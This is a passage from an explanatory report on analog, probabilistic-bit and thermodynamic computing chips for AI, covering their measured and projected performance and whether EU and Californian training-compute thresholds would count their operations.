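| Microsoft optical computer (Kalinin and colleagues) | Recognising small images, 256 weights | 99.8% agreement with a simulation of the machine | 500 TOPS/W | Measured accuracy, projected energy |
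| EnCharge EN100 (Peddie) | No published benchmark | No figure | About 24 TOPS/W | Company specifications |
| Lumai Iris Nova (Lumai) | Llama with 70 billion parameters | No figure | Up to 90% less than conventional systems | Company statement |

IBM's speech model is the strongest measured result. It comes from a standard industry benchmark, and the researchers loaded its weights without retraining it to tolerate noise. The analog crossbars did about 99 per cent of the operations. However, the model does not use attention. The chips also have no digital processors of their own, so a finished product would need extra circuits. ALBERT does use attention, and it reuses the same weights in all 12 of its layers, which helped IBM fit it on one chip.

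In Microsoft's machine, 16 tiny lights represent the inputs, the pixels of a liquid-crystal panel dim the light according to the weights, and sensors add up what gets through. Analog electronics then send the result back to the lights about every 20 nanoseconds until the signal stops changing. The loop stays analog, so the machine needs converters only at the beginning and the end. The researchers extended it from 256 to 4,096 weights by running 16 small models in turn. But most of the weights in the image test were digital, because a conventional layer with 12,544 weights first reduced each image to 16 numbers. The projected 500 TOPS/W is for a future machine with 100 million weights, and the largest version that Kalinin and colleagues envisage would hold two billion.

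Lumai's Iris Nova is a hybrid, with an optical unit for what the company calls the core mathematical operations and digital processors for control and software. The announcement is hard to judge because Lumai gave no accuracy or speed figures and did not specify what share of the work the optical unit does. If a hybrid counts, Llama 70B is the largest model run on real analog hardware. The largest with a published accuracy measurement appears to be IBM's speech model, which is about 1,500 times smaller.

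### How close the chips are to replacing GPUs

Capacity has long been an obstacle. Wright and colleagues put the limit for rewritable crossbars at about a million parameters per array and fewer than 100 million per chip, while the largest AI models have around a trillion parameters. IBM used five chips to hold the 45 million weights of its speech model. At that rate, the hundred-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need about 11,000 chips.

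The IBM–Micron chip could change this by stacking layers of flash memory, which fits 4.8 million weights into each square millimetre, compared with tens of thousands in IBM's earlier chips. The same hundred-billion-parameter model would then need about 21,000 square millimetres of silicon, or about 26 of the largest chips that factories normally make. That estimate leaves out the digital hardware for attention and the links between chips, and the prototype holds only 24 million weights. Even so, the estimate suggests that capacity may soon stop being the main obstacle to analog inference.

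Wright and colleagues suggest building a finished model permanently into hardware at the factory, which would give up the ability to rewrite its weights. The start-up Taalas has already done this digitally with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which reportedly runs about ten times faster than on a GPU and uses a tenth of the power. An analog version might use a block of patterned glass and could in principle hold at least a thousand times as many parameters as today's largest models. That estimate comes from rough calculations, and nobody has built such a device at scale. It could not be used for training, because its weights would be fixed.

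Commercial analog chips are mostly aimed at smaller devices. EnCharge announced the EN100 in May 2025 for laptops, workstations and similar equipment, but by November 2026 it had not published a price, a shipping date or any sales. Peddie calculated that if the chip has to stream a model's weights from its onboard memory, it could produce at most about ten tokens per second from a seven-billion-parameter model. Memory speed sets this limit, and analog arithmetic doesn't improve it. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that TetraMem's MLX300, intended for audio, vision and small language models, reached tape-out in October with room for 64 million 4-bit parameters. Lumai is the exception because it sells to data centres. Its server is available for evaluation, and the company says the UK's AI Research Resource, a public computing programme, has selected it as a key supplier.

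As of December 2026, analog hardware is a possible competitor to GPUs for inference, but it has produced good measured results only on small models. No demonstration comes close to training a model that would cross a legal compute threshold. Kalinin and colleagues cite an estimate that inference accounts for 90 per cent of AI's energy use in commercial deployments, so a chip that could only run trained models might still take over much of the work that GPUs do now.

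## Probabilistic-bit chips: how they compute and what they can run

An analog crossbar does the same multiplications as a GPU, but less exactly. Chips built from p-bits draw random samples, which programmers must find ways to turn into useful answers. Kaiser and Datta (2021), in *Probabilistic computing with p-bits*, contrast p-bits with ordinary bits, which hold a definite 0 or 1, and with the qubits of quantum computers. They emulated systems of thousands of p-bits and argued that such machines could speed up many algorithms that already rely on random numbers. Kerem Çamsarı and colleagues formally introduced the p-bit in 2017, according to *Self-correcting High-speed Opto-electronic Probabilistic Computer* (2025).

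### The update rule

Engineers can get the randomness from several sources. Northwestern University (2025) announced a p-bit computer that gets it from magnetic tunnel junctions, which are tiny magnetic devices. The start-up Extropic uses the noise in ordinary transistors, and the largest p-bit machine so far imitates randomness with digital circuits. In all of them, each p-bit follows the same rule:

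probability of a 1 = σ(2 × (bias + sum of weight × neighbour))

The bias pushes the p-bit towards 1 or 0 regardless of its neighbours. Each weight sets the strength of one connection, or coupling, to another p-bit. A neighbour at 1 counts as +1, and a neighbour at 0 counts as −1. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns the total into the probability that the p-bit will be 1. A total of zero gives 50 per cent, a large positive total makes a 1 almost certain, and a large negative total makes a 0 almost certain. Two connected p-bits therefore tend to match if the weight between them is positive and to differ if it is negative.

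### Gibbs sampling with two p-bits

Take two p-bits, A and B, coupled with weight 1. A has a bias of 0.5 and B has none. Both start at 0.

1. A updates. Its total is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, which gives a 27 per cent chance of a 1. Suppose a 1 comes up.
2. B updates. Its total is 2 × (0 + 1) = 2, which gives an 88 per cent chance. Suppose a 1 comes up again.
3. A updates again. Its total is now 2 × (0.5 + 1) = 3, so it stays at 1 with a probability of 95 per cent.

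The circuits go on taking turns. Each draw is random, but over a long run the pair spends a predictable share of its time in each of the four possible states:

| A | B | Energy | e^(−energy) | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 4.48 | 64% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 9% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 3% |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.65 | 24% |

The energy here is −(0.5 × A + A × B), again counting a 0 as −1. This energy is a score, not electrical energy, and states with a low score come up more often. To calculate the shares directly, a programmer would have to divide each entry in the fourth column by the column's sum, 6.96. That sum has one term for every possible state. Two p-bits have four states, but the 269,568 p-bits on Extropic's newest chip have so many that the number of states is more than 81,000 digits long. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) explains that the turn-taking procedure,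 known as Gibbs sampling, gives samples in the right proportions without computing the sum.

Only p-bits that are coupled to each other have to update at different times. If designers connect them like the squares of a chessboard, with black squares coupled only to white ones, all the black p-bits can update at once, followed by all the white ones. A full round takes two steps, however large the board is.

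### Energy-based models and slow mixing

An energy-based model uses this procedure to imitate data. Some p-bits represent the data, such as the pixels of a black-and-white picture, and others, called latent variables, capture patterns among the pixels. Training adjusts the biases and weights until pictures like those in the training set have low energy. Gibbs sampling then produces new pictures of the same kind.

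Training adjusts the weight between two p-bits by comparing how often they agree when the data p-bits are fixed to real examples with how often they agree when the network runs freely. If they agree more often with real examples, the weight goes up. Gibbs sampling estimates both frequencies, so a p-bit chip could do much of the work of training such a model as well as running it.

The samples are useful only if the network moves readily among all its likely states, which statisticians call mixing. Mixing can fail with just two p-bits. With no biases and a coupling of 1, the pair is as likely to be at 1 and 1 as at 0 and 0, and about one update in eight breaks the match. With a coupling of 5, the two matching states are still equally likely, but only about one update in 22,000 breaks the match, so a thousand samples would probably include only one of those states.

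Models of real data have this problem on a much larger scale. Extropic gives the example of a model trained on pictures of dogs and aeroplanes. Almost nothing in the data lies between the two, so the model gives any mixture of them a high energy. A sampler that starts with a dog has to cross this barrier to reach an aeroplane, and the time it needs grows exponentially with the barrier's height. The better a single energy-based model fits varied data, the longer it takes to sample, which Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) call the mixing–expressivity trade-off in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*. Slow sampling also disrupts training, because averages taken from a stuck network can push the weights in the wrong direction.

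### The million-p-bit machine

*Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Aadit, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest p-bit computer to date, which a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, built with Siemens. It consists of 18 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), digital chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Each FPGA stores the weights for its own p-bits in on-chip memory and sends neighbouring FPGAs only the current states of the p-bits on their shared boundary, at one bit each. The million p-bits each update a million times a second, for a total of 10^12 updates a second.

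The main test was a spin glass, a standard problem from physics. The million p-bits form a cube, 100 to a side, and each has up to six neighbours. Half the couplings, chosen at random, favour neighbours that match, and the rest favour neighbours that differ. No arrangement satisfies them all, and finding the best one is very hard. The machine searches by annealing. It starts with weak couplings, so the p-bits flip freely, and strengthens them in steps until the network settles into a low-energy state.

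The machine came within a set distance of the best known energy in 1.13 seconds, while an Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada GPU took 19.6 seconds. The machine was 17 times as fast, but it drew 1,440 watts to the GPU's 297, so the GPU used only 3.6 times as much electricity. A faster setting raised these ratios to 25 and 5.1. Including the time needed to load a new problem, the machine was about seven times as fast as the GPU.

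The 17-fold lead also depends on which GPU program is used for comparison. The team's program took 20 picoseconds per update, but Aadit and colleagues acknowledge that programs written for this particular lattice have needed only 3 to 5 picoseconds on an older GPU. The lead over one of those would be roughly three- or fourfold. The team says such programs work only for this one regular problem, while its machine and its own GPU program can handle any sparse network.

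Much larger gains appear only in projections. The team laid out a dedicated 7-nanometre chip and estimated that, on a smaller problem with 50,653 p-bits, it would be 880 times as fast as the GPU and use 24,000 times less energy. Çamsarı, who leads the group, says TSMC could already build a chip with three million p-bits, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Çamsari & Chowdhury "p-computers Keep Winning"*, but that claim also rests on simulation.

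The machine contains no exotic hardware, which matters for AI governance. Anyone with enough FPGAs, or even an ordinary GPU, can run the same algorithm, so "p-bit" describes what a circuit does, not what it is made of. The machine also tolerated out-of-date information well. When the FPGAs exchanged their boundary states often enough, its answers improved at the same rate as those of a single undivided GPU, and when it ran too fast for that, quality fell gradually. Large p-bit machines might therefore work with slower links between chips than a GPU cluster needs.

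None of these tests involved a language model. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, UC Santa Barbara's summary for general readers, describes the machine as "a testbed, not a finished product". It mentions related work on diffusion-style models and on picking out the most relevant terms in attention layers. Çamsarı has co-founded a start-up, Flucta, to sell p-bit hardware for AI inference.

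### Extropic's prototype and its image model

Extropic has tried to make p-bits cheap enough to put in very large numbers on one chip. Its first chip, X0, dates from early 2025 and contains a small set of circuits that produce random outputs and are made only from transistors. In October 2025 the company revealed XTR-0, a desktop kit that connects X0 chips to a conventional processor and an FPGA, and it has since shipped dozens of them. According to Extropic's *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025), each p-bit can flip millions to hundreds of millions of times a second, and each flip takes a ten-thousandth of the energy of a floating-point addition. The company concedes that X0 is too small to be commercially useful. It built the chip to show that a mainstream chip process can make working p-bits. Earlier designs often relied on magnetic tunnel junctions, which manufacturers have yet to integrate closely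 with commercial transistors.

The company addresses slow mixing with the denoising thermodynamic model, which borrows from diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator. A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise to a picture, so it can start from pure noise and produce a picture step by step. Jelinčič and colleagues gave each step its own energy-based model. Each model only has to make the picture slightly less noisy, so its output stays close to its input and its energy barriers stay low. A chain of these models can therefore represent varied data on which a single model would get stuck.

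They tested chains of two to eight models on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, which they reduced to pure black and white. Each model was a 70 × 70 grid of p-bits, most of them with 12 neighbours. No chip of this kind existed, so the researchers simulated the grids on GPUs and estimated what the hardware would consume. They multiplied the number of steps, the rounds of sampling in each, the number of p-bits and the energy per p-bit update, which they put at about 2 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule). For the longest chain this gives:

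8 × 250 × 4,900 × 2 femtojoules ≈ 20 nanojoules per picture

A conventional model that made pictures of similar quality on a GPU needed about 10,000 times as much energy. Only the random-number circuit behind the estimate has been measured in a laboratory. The researchers expect a finished device to use more energy than estimated, though generally by less than a factor of ten. That would still leave a large advantage, but on a task that is trivial by current standards.

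Jelinčič and colleagues also report trouble with scaling. Adding latent p-bits improved the pictures only if each p-bit also had more neighbours, which means more wiring, and larger models needed more rounds of sampling. They write that it would be naive to expect a layout that suits the wiring to suit arbitrarily complex data as well, and propose hybrids that combine p-bits with neural networks. In a first attempt on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a neural network translated between pictures and p-bits. The hybrid matched a conventional image generator whose neural network used about ten times as many parameters and floating-point operations. If hybrids like this worked at scale, a model's FLOP count would leave out much of the computation that produced its output.

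*From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) proposes another way to divide the work. At each step of a diffusion model, a neural network on a GPU estimates how to clean up each element of the picture, and a p-bit computer samples the next version. Both designs still use a digital processor.

### Z1 and its speed

Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced the company's first large chip, Z1, in summer 2026. The chip had just reached tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. It has 269,568 p-bits in eight cores, each p-bit has 16 neighbours, and the sampling rate is over 50 million updates a second. The chip is less than 12 millimetres on each side and should draw under one watt. Extropic plans to sell a small stick with two chips and a server card with 16, and its *Thermodynamic Hardware* lists both for early access in 2027. No measurements of a working Z1 have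 appeared.

The company also plans a cluster of a billion p-bits in 2027, which would take about 3,700 Z1 chips on some 230 cards. At one watt each, the chips would draw about 3.7 kilowatts in total, roughly a third of what an eight-chip H100 system needs, although the accompanying processors would add to the total.

Extropic has not published a speed for Z1 in operations per second, but its specifications are enough to calculate one. Whenever a p-bit updates, its circuit adds up 16 stored weights, each with a plus or minus sign that depends on one neighbour. If handling one weight in this way counts as one coupling update, then:

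269,568 p-bits × 16 couplings × 50 million updates per second ≈ 2.2 × 10^14 coupling updates per second

Neighbouring p-bits cannot update at the same time, so the true rate may be half of this, 1.1 × 10^14, if each clock tick updates only half the p-bits. Extropic's description does not make clear which figure is right.

An H100 can do about 5 × 10^14 multiply-accumulates per second, and one Z1 can do almost half as many coupling updates, but the two operations differ. A multiply-accumulate on the H100 typically combines two 16-bit numbers and gives a definite answer, whereas a coupling update adds or subtracts one weight, and the result is only the probability of a random flip. Anyone rating the chip under a rule written for multiply-accumulates would first have to decide how many coupling updates count as one multiply-accumulate.

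### Z1T: a language model for p-bits

Z1T, which Extropic presented in September 2026, gives one possible conversion rate, because it uses p-bits to do the arithmetic of a neural network. Four p-bits represent one number by contributing ±1/4, ±1/8, ±1/16 and ±1/32, which allows 16 values. An output p-bit has 16 couplings, so it can take four of these numbers as inputs. Its average over many samples is a smooth function (the hyperbolic tangent) of the weighted sum of the four numbers, which is what an artificial neuron computes. Averaging four times as many samples adds one bit of precision.

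Extropic's speed estimate assumes 32 samples per result. A neuron with four inputs then needs 16 × 32 = 512 coupling updates to do the work of four multiply-accumulates, or 128 updates per multiply-accumulate. A Z1 could therefore do at most about 1.7 × 10^12 multiply-accumulates per second, roughly 300 times fewer than an H100. It would do them at low precision but use less than a watt.

The wiring forced large changes to the model. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron in a layer 512 numbers wide can use all 512 inputs, but in Z1T it uses four. Its weights have only 4 bits each. Z1T also replaces standard attention, which needs large dense multiplications, with a simpler scheme that keeps running totals over earlier tokens. An FPGA beside the Z1 chips does what they can't, including the running totals, the additions that link one layer to the next, and the final readout, which scores every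 token in the vocabulary as the possible next token.

Extropic trained Z1T models of different sizes on web text and measured their loss, the average error in predicting the next token. The loss fell smoothly as training compute rose, from about 6.5 at 2 × 10^14 FLOP to about 4.3 at 2 × 10^18. A loss of 4.3 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 74 equally likely tokens. None of the models matched GPT-2 small, a dense model from 2019 with 85 million parameters excluding its readout, which has a loss of about 3.4, equivalent to 30 tokens. By extending the trend, Extropic estimates that matching it would take about 9.5 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly ten times what a dense model needs.

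In a separate experiment, the company compared a fully dense model with sparse versions of a standard design. It varied one setting from 4 to 128, which fixed both the number of inputs per neuron and the number of recent tokens that attention covered. At the same number of parameters, dense models made better use of each FLOP, and sparse models had to be deeper and wider to hold that many parameters. Sparse models therefore follow a scaling law, but from a worse starting point. The largest Z1T runs used about a five-millionth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, and nobody knows whether the trend continues that far. The published losses also leave out the rounding from expressing each layer's output in p-bits, so a real chip would probably do somewhat worse.

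**How much energy would they save?** The claim of a more than hundredfold saving is for a four-layer model. Extropic estimates that the model would use 294.5 nanojoules per token, with 8.7 used by the Z1 chips and the rest by the FPGA, and that an H100 would use 40.9 microjoules, or 139 times as much. Extropic calculated these figures using measurements of p-bits on X0. They exclude the energy needed to move data between the FPGA and the Z1 chips, and Extropic did not work out how many Z1 chips the model would need.

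The comparison also assumes that the H100 reaches only 10 per cent of its peak speed, and it excludes the final readout from both chips' totals. Extropic says that running the readout on the FPGA would raise its total to about 136.4 microjoules, more than 400 times the figure without it, but gives no matching figure for the H100. The last two columns of the table therefore use a calculation based on Extropic's assumptions. The readout multiplies 512 numbers by a row of weights for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. This takes about 51 million FLOP, each using 0.177 picojoules when the H100 runs at its peak speed.

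| Share of peak speed the H100 reaches | H100 energy per token, no readout | Z1T's advantage, no readout | H100 energy per token, with readout | Z1T compared with H100, with readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.9 µJ | 139 times less | about 132 µJ | about the same |
| 50% | 8.2 µJ | 28 times less | about 26 µJ | 5 times more |
| 100% | 4.1 µJ | 14 times less | about 13 µJ | 10 times more |

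The system as Extropic describes it would therefore save no energy on a complete token. Extropic points out that a GPU or another accelerator could do the readout instead. On the same assumptions, a Z1 paired with an H100 would use about 30 per cent less energy than the H100 alone. The readout makes up most of the arithmetic in this tiny model but a smaller share in larger ones, falling to about 5 per cent in the largest version of GPT-2.

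The comparison has a second problem, which would not shrink with size. Extropic's figure for the H100 assumes a dense version of the model, in which each neuron uses all 512 inputs, while each neuron on Z1T uses only four. If the GPU could skip the multiplications that Z1T leaves out, its energy use would fall from 40.9 microjoules to about 0.3, the same as Z1T's. In practice, GPUs handle scattered connections badly and would save much less. But a smaller dense model could probably match Z1T's quality, so nobody would choose one that large. A fair test would compare the energy each kind of hardware needs to reach the same loss, and Extropic has not published one.

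Extropic expects Z1T to generate about 17,000 tokens per second, and measured about 9,800 on an H100 with optimised software. But the H100 was generating a single stream of text, and the model was so small that it used 0.006 per cent of the GPU's capacity. Extropic says that GPUs would be much more efficient if they handled many requests together, as commercial services do.

Extropic designed Z1 before it had transformers in mind, so later chips may suit them better. The company thinks moving more of the FPGA's work onto p-bits could raise the energy saving to a thousandfold. The Z1 layers alone would use about 1/4,700 as much energy as the H100, on the same assumptions as the 139-fold figure.

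### What outsiders make of it

Z1T has had little outside scrutiny. MindStudio, which blogs about AI tools, says researchers can inspect the training recipe and train similar models on ordinary GPUs. They can't run the released weights as intended because Z1 is not yet on sale. Normal Computing, which makes a different kind of thermodynamic chip, objects that p-bit hardware requires users to train new models. It is a competitor, but Z1T supports its objection, since Extropic had to redesign the transformer and train it from scratch, whereas IBM could load an existing speech model onto its analog chips.

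Academics who work on related hardware expect slow progress. In *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*, published in Communications of the ACM, David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute compares the field's current state to the invention of the transistor and thinks it will probably take decades to reach its full potential. David Atienza of the Swiss university EPFL says that scaling the technology to large language models without losing performance "remains a challenge". Both were talking about thermodynamic computing in general, which also includes chips without p-bits.

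## Thermodynamic chips for linear algebra

The first machine from Normal Computing, the start-up that criticised p-bit hardware, inverts matrices and draws random samples. The same method can solve systems of linear equations. Unlike p-bits, which are always 0 or 1, the variables in Normal's machines can take many values.

### Computing by settling

The method needs one circuit for each unknown in the equations. An engineer couples the circuits according to a matrix A, so that each voltage affects the others, and applies a constant push to each circuit according to a list of numbers b. Noise then shakes all the voltages. Aifer, Donatella and colleagues (2023), in *Thermodynamic Linear Algebra*, describe the motion with an equation that in suitable units is:

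dx = −(Ax − b)dt + noise

Here x is the list of voltages, and dx is how much they change in a short time dt. The first term is a pull that vanishes when Ax equals b. After a while the circuits reach equilibrium, where the voltages still jitter but their averages no longer change. The noise averages to zero, so the pull must too. A times the average of x therefore equals b, so the average of x is A⁻¹b, the solution of Ax = b.

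The size of the jitter gives a second answer, the inverse of A. In a single circuit with one coefficient, a, the pull shrinks the squared deviation from the average at a rate of 2a times its current size, while noise at temperature T adds to it at a rate of 2T. These effects balance when the squared deviation averages T/a, so measuring the jitter gives 1/a. With several circuits, the same balance makes the covariances, which measure how much each voltage varies and how far the voltages vary together, equal T × A⁻¹.

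Two unknowns are enough to see both results:

2x₁ + x₂ = 4

x₁ + 2x₂ = 5

If both voltages start at zero, the pull on x₁ is 4 and the pull on x₂ is 5, so both rise. Their averages settle at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, which solves the equations. With T set to 1, each voltage has a variance of 0.67. Their covariance is −0.33, because when one is above its average the other tends to be below. These values match the inverse of the matrix, which has 0.67 in its two diagonal entries and −0.33 in the other two.

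The Peking University solver also settles on the answer to Ax = b, but noise only makes its answer worse, whereas a thermodynamic computer uses noise to compute the inverse of A. For this to work, A must be symmetric, and every disturbance must shrink back towards the average. Users can convert other invertible matrices to this form, but the converted problem takes longer to settle.

### The eight-cell prototype

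*Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023) describes Normal's first test of the idea. The test used a circuit board with eight cells, each containing an inductor and an adjustable capacitor, and 28 links that connected every pair of cells. Each capacitor had four settings, and each link could be positive, negative or off, so the board could represent only matrices made from those few values.

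The team inverted a 4×4 matrix on half the cells and an 8×8 matrix on three copies of the board. After 12,000 readings, which take a millisecond at the board's full sampling rate, the estimated inverses looked much like the true ones, and the three boards gave similar results. The error fell as the readings accumulated but levelled off above zero. The researchers think this was partly because some capacitors differed from their labelled values. More averaging can't remove this error, because the inaccurate capacitors make the board invert a slightly different matrix from the intended one.

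The board also drew samples from an eight-variable Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in eight dimensions), and the spread of each voltage agreed well with theory. The researchers then tried two small AI tasks, using a digital computer for the steps the board didn't perform. First, they fitted a curve with error bars to eight noisy points from a sine wave. Second, they estimated how unsure a small neural network should be about points unlike its training data, and the results were fairly close to those from a digital computer.

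A digital chip, an FPGA, generated the noise that drove the prototype's circuits. It produced a repeating sequence of bits that looked random, and filters smoothed the sequence into something close to natural noise. The prototype therefore tested the mathematics of the method, but it provides little evidence about how much energy a chip driven by its own thermal noise would save.

### What the speed-up claims leave out

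Interest in the method comes largely from a theoretical result. Aifer, Donatella and colleagues calculated how the time needed for several tasks grows with the number of unknowns, d. The time also depends on the permitted error, ε, and the condition number, κ, which is the ratio of the matrix's strongest pull to its weakest. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Task | Best digital methods | Thermodynamic method |
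|---|---|---|
| Solving Ax = b | d^2.3 or d²√κ, whichever is smaller | dκ²/ε² |
| Inverting A | d^2.3 | d²κ/ε² |
| Finding the determinant of A | d^2.3 | dκ(ln κ)³/ε² |

The team describes the advantage as proportional to d. For inversion, that holds against the methods in everyday use, whose running time grows as d³, but not against the fastest methods known in theory. In exchange, the method's running time depends heavily on κ and ε, as the formulas show.

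The condition number matters because the weakest pull in the circuits determines how long they take to settle. In the example with two unknowns, κ is 3. If the two coefficients of 1 were 1.98 instead, the two equations would be almost identical, κ would be 199, and the slowest part of the settling would take 50 times as long. *Digitally Optimized Initializations for Fast Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) proposes giving the circuits a better starting state, which might shorten the settling time.

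A precise answer requires many readings because it is an average of noisy ones. The average of 100 independent readings of x₁ in the example would typically be off by 0.08, and the average of 10,000 by 0.008, so each extra decimal digit takes a hundred times as many readings. Getting within one part in 65,536, the resolution of a 16-bit number, would take about three billion. Engineers can reduce the noise relative to the signal when solving Ax = b, but Aifer, Donatella and colleagues derived a minimum for energy multiplied by time, so a faster answer of the same quality takes more energy. Reducing the noise doesn't help with inversion, because the answer is calculated from the jitter, which shrinks too.

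Loading the matrix also takes time, because a digital computer first has to convert the d² entries of A into component values. In the team's model of a complete machine, this step took most of the time in every case. The loading step also weakens the theoretical claim. If κ stays fixed, its duration grows with d at the same rate as the running time of conjugate gradient, the digital method that scales as d²√κ. For a single set of equations, the thermodynamic machine's lead would therefore stop growing with d. The lead could keep growing if a user loaded one matrix and solved the equations for many different lists b.

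Even with loading included, the modelled machine was competitive with a GPU at 1,000 and 5,000 unknowns, especially for quick, rough answers. It did poorly at 100 unknowns, and conjugate gradient eventually reached better answers. But the model did not include analog imprecision, and the theory assumes that engineers can set every coupling exactly and switch it instantly.

Those assumptions become harder to meet as the machine grows. Melanson and colleagues estimated that a larger version of their board would draw Gaussian samples faster than an Nvidia A6000 GPU once it had about 3,000 cells, and ten times as fast with 10,000. Connecting each of 10,000 cells to every other would take about 50 million couplings, compared with 28 in the prototype. The estimate also assumes components with 16 bits of precision, while the prototype's couplings had only three settings each.

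### CN101, a digital successor

Normal switched to digital storage for its first chip, CN101, instead of building that larger analog machine. Belateche (2025), in *Scaling Thermodynamic Compute*, explains that the prototype could sample only from Gaussian distributions and that unwanted electrical effects and mismatched components make large all-analog designs difficult. CN101 stores each variable as a 32-bit number in a digital register. It has four tiles of 64 variables each, and circuits on each tile calculate how the variables affect one another. The tiles run on separate local clocks, and a network on the chip connects them. Belateche also argues against using p-bits, because building 32-bit variables out of them would take 1,024 times as many couplings.

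With digital storage, the variables no longer depend on exact capacitor values, but the theoretical speed-up may not carry over. Aifer, Donatella and colleagues stress that their result depends on circuits that evolve continuously under physical laws, not on a digital imitation of the process. CN101 updates stored numbers, and Normal Computing called the chip "A Digital Thermodynamic Computer for Generative AI" in the title of an August 2026 research post. Its speed therefore has to be measured.

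CN101 reached tape-out in June or July 2025; Normal has given both dates. ARIA, the British research agency that helps fund the work, reported in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (March 2026) that the chip had produced data in its first test in August 2025. The agency called this an early signal and said it was unclear how far the approach could scale or whether it would work across different models. It gave no speed, accuracy or energy figures. The thousandfold energy saving that Normal advertises is a target for later chips on selected tasks.

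### What AI could use it for

Normal designed CN101 mainly to run diffusion models. At each step, a conventional program calculates a precise change to every number and adds Gaussian noise. In *Lattice Random Walk Discretisations of Stochastic Differential Equations*, Duffield, Aifer and colleagues (2025) instead move each number up or down by a fixed amount, and use the calculated change only to set the probability of each direction. Suppose that in the two-unknown example x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 2, so the pull on x₁ is 2. With a time step of 0.02, x₁ would have a 60 per cent chance of going up by 0.2 and a 40 per cent chance of going down by 0.2. The average move is 0.04, the same as in the conventional method.

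A fixed move suits stochastic computing, which represents a number as the share of 1s in a random stream of bits. A single AND gate, one of the simplest digital circuits, can then multiply two numbers. If 50 per cent of one stream and 60 per cent of another are 1s, both streams have a 1 at the same time in 30 per cent of cases. Reading the result normally requires a long stream, which can cancel the savings. The random walk avoids this because it needs only one or two random bits per variable at each step.

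Duffield and colleagues tested the random walk on Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator with over eight billion parameters. With 50 steps, the images were as good as the conventional method's, and with 25 they were grainier. However, the team did not test it on stochastic-computing hardware, and the paper's detailed circuit method works only for linear problems. An image generator uses a large neural network to calculate the change at each step, and the random walk has to run that network as often as the conventional method does.

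Other researchers want to remove the network and store what it has learned in the couplings. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) describes circuits that would turn noise into structured data through their natural motion, but demonstrates them only in digital simulation. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that such a machine could use over ten million times less energy than the neural network it learned to imitate, with slightly lower accuracy. That estimate also comes from a simulated machine, which the researchers trained on a digital computer.

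Thermodynamic hardware could help train ordinary neural networks through second-order optimisation. *Scalable Thermodynamic Second-order Optimization* (2025) proposes loading matrices that arise during training into coupled circuits and letting the circuits settle to help calculate each update. GPUs would still have to pass data forwards and backwards through the model. Anatrix tried the same kind of training with its analog solver.

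*Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) explains the resulting limit with Amdahl's law. If a specialized chip can take over a share s of the running time, the whole job can run at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. If solving matrix equations took a fifth of the training time, a chip that did it instantly would make training only 1.25 times as fast. The speedup could be larger if the chip made a training method with fewer updates practical, because that would reduce the GPUs' work too. Nobody has shown such a reduction with thermodynamic hardware.

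The existing hardware is also very small. A matrix for a layer 10,000 numbers wide has 100 million entries, about 1,500 times as many as a matrix for CN101's 256 variables. Training would also require new matrices as the model changed. Normal Computing's *Normal ASICs* schedules a successor for 2026, CN201, which would have at least 1,000 variables and generate images, but the company's news page listed no announcement of it by 3 December. The roadmap's last milestone, for 2029, is generating video like the short clips in UCF-101, a research dataset. None of the milestones involves training a large language model.

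## Do training thresholds count what these chips do?

Whether training thresholds count what these chips do depends more on what a developer trains than on the chip. If a company trained a transformer on analog chips, it could work out the training compute almost as easily as for GPUs. If it trained an energy-based model by sampling on p-bits, nobody could say with confidence how many operations that took. Nobody has done either at a legally relevant scale, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on either. For now, the only guides are the wording of the laws and the European Commission's instructions for counting training compute.

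### What the laws mean by an operation

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines its unit, the floating-point operation, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Floating-point numbers are a subset of the real numbers that computers typically represent as an integer scaled by an exponent. California's law refers instead to "integer or floating-point operations" and does not define an operation, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

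The EU definition is already ambiguous for digital chips, a problem the American phrase avoids. Many accelerators can multiply 4-bit or 8-bit integers, and a narrow reading of the definition would exclude that arithmetic. A broader reading would count it, because the Act defines floating-point numbers by their values, and 3 is one of those values however a chip stores it. The broader reading makes more sense for a law about capability.

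The same difficulty is greater for an analog crossbar. Its inputs and outputs are digital numbers, but it computes with voltages, conductances and currents. A company that wanted a low count could argue that the chip performs an operation only when a converter reads or writes a digital number. A GPU needs 262,144 multiply-accumulates, or 524,288 operations, to multiply a list of inputs by a 512 × 512 block of weights. A crossbar that stores the same block takes in 512 numbers and puts out 512, so the company would report 1,024 operations, about a five-hundredth as many.

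That argument is weak. The crossbar multiplies numbers and adds the products, which is a mathematical operation in the ordinary sense. The word "typically" in the EU definition also allows for unusual ways of representing a number. A court that considered the law's purpose would probably count the multiplications.

A p-bit's flip is harder to classify. Adding up the weights from its neighbours resembles arithmetic, but the flip itself is random. The EU definition includes "assignment", a programmer's term for giving a variable a value, so setting a p-bit to 1 might qualify. The American phrase doesn't mention assignment, though a p-bit's values, 0 and 1, are integers. The answer could also depend on how engineers build the p-bit. The million-p-bit machine from Santa Barbara adds stored numbers in digital circuits, so an American regulator could count integer additions. A chip that ran the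 same algorithm but added the weights by combining electric currents might perform no integer additions.

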